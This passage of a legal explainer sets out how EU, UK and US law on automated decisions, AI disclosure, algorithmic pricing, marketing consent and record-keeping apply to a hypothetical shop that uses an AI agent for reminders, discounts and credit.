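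European data protection authorities take the same view of most targeted advertising, but they allow exceptions. Using someone's personal data to set a price so high that she effectively couldn't buy the product could be a significant effect. Giving some customers 10% off falls well short of that, but it would come closer if the agent exploited what it knew about a customer's money problems.

Credit is different because the GDPR gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. If the shop lets people pay in instalments, an automatic refusal can deny someone goods she could otherwise afford. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The shop therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 just by using another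 company's software to score customers.

A reminder about a missed payment may not be a decision, but the agent probably makes one if it also closes the customer's account or passes her debt to a collection agency. The shop then needs a legal basis under Article 22, such as the customer's explicit consent, a specific law, or a contract with her for which the decision is necessary. If it relies on consent or a contract, it also has to let her give her side, challenge the decision and have a person reconsider it.

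Having an employee click "approve" without looking doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. The authorities expect a reviewer to have the power and competence to change the outcome, and to consider the relevant data. Approvals that took only a second or two each would be evidence against the shop.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most of their significant decisions about people by software alone, if they tell the person affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A decision now counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, and approving a decision without reading it still wouldn't count as meaningful.

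### Must the shop tell the customer?

Under the CMA's guidance, a company should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, and it mustn't mislead them into thinking that a person is providing the service. It doesn't have to label every message that an AI agent writes. A shop's reminder about boots probably needs no label, because few people would choose different boots if they knew that software wrote it. But signing the reminder "Sam", as Cursor did with its support emails, would give customers the false impression that a person wrote it.

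Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule clearly covers chatbots. It is less clear whether it covers a one-way reminder, since the customer only receives the message. If the agent also answers customers' replies, the shop should assume that the rule applies.

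The provider of the system must inform people, and the provider is often the software supplier, not the shop. A shop that develops an agent and puts it into service under its own name can also be a provider. In the Munich case, the court described Google as the provider of its AI Overviews. However, it found that the AI Act gave the publishers no right to an injunction and relied on German law instead.

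New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, covers companies that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set the price she sees. They must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters near the price. The hypothetical shop's discount model uses each customer's past orders to decide whether she gets 10% off, so its offers to New Yorkers would probably need the notice. An offer sent to everyone, or to a random half of customers, would not use personal data this way.

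### Can the shop send the message at all?

An accurate message with a proper discount can still be illegal if the company had no right to send it. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act lets companies send marketing emails without prior consent. The subject line must not be deceptive, the email must include a postal address and a way to opt out, and the company must honor an opt-out within ten business days. Automated marketing texts have stricter rules and generally require the customer's prior written consent, so an agent's choice between email and text determines which rules apply.

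European law, by contrast, requires a company to get consent before it sends marketing emails to individuals. It makes an exception for existing customers if the company obtained their addresses during a sale, is advertising similar products of its own, and gave them an easy way to refuse marketing emails when it collected their addresses and in every message since.

The shopper in the example has ordered before and agreed to marketing, so the shop can write to her about her abandoned basket. Someone who entered her address at the checkout for the first time and then left has bought nothing, so in the EU the shop would probably need her consent to write to her. The British exception also covers negotiations for a sale, which might include an unfinished checkout, but the shop must still have given her a way to refuse marketing when she entered her address.

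If a customer objects to direct marketing, the GDPR requires the company to stop using her data for it, including for any related profiling. The agent should therefore not collect her order history or estimate how likely she is to buy, even if the email would be blocked at the last step. The shop's program checks consent after fetching the customer's record, so the record it fetches should contain only her objection.

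A missed-payment notice isn't marketing, so these consent rules don't restrict it in the same way. But if the agent adds "and take 10% off your next pair", the notice becomes an advertisement, and some recipients may have refused to receive advertising.

### Must the shop keep records or have a person watch?

Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act require automatic logs and human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not ordinary marketing. An agent that decides who may pay in instalments could therefore face both duties, while one that only sends reminders faces neither. The EU has postponed the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

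Data protection law already applies to the reminders. If the shop relies on a customer's consent to send her marketing, it must be able to prove that she consented. It must also delete personal data it no longer needs, though the law sets no fixed period for this. A customer can ask for a copy of her data, which would normally include what the decision record contains about her, so employees should write their reasons for a credit knowing she may read them.

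The court cases give the shop another reason to keep records. Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it didn't produce the contract. Google had to show that some of its AI's harmful claims were true, and PPC Land reports that Google couldn't show that any person or software had checked them. In England, a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. The shop could keep the message and the terms of the offer for that long only for customers who ordered, because the time limit doesn't justify keeping every full record.

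The CMA wants "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. The examples in its guidance say that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the marketing campaign, the exchanges about refunds, and any complaints, which is looser than approving every message. A weekly sample of about 600 reminders seems compatible with that, but the guidance gives no sample size, and a company can't treat that sample as a safe harbour.

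The CMA also tells companies to test an agent before they deploy it and to use the results. The Hamm court, applying a different law, similarly faulted Aesthetify for not anticipating an obvious question. For the shop, this means testing the claims its agent is most likely to make, about prices, stock, returns and materials, before the agent sends its first email.

More guidance may follow. TLT's *Agentic AI* reports that a forum of four British regulators, including the data protection authority, asked for views on AI agents at the end of 2025. The CMA published its guidance a few months later, but it covers only consumer law, so a company that follows it still has to check the rules on personal data and marketing consent.
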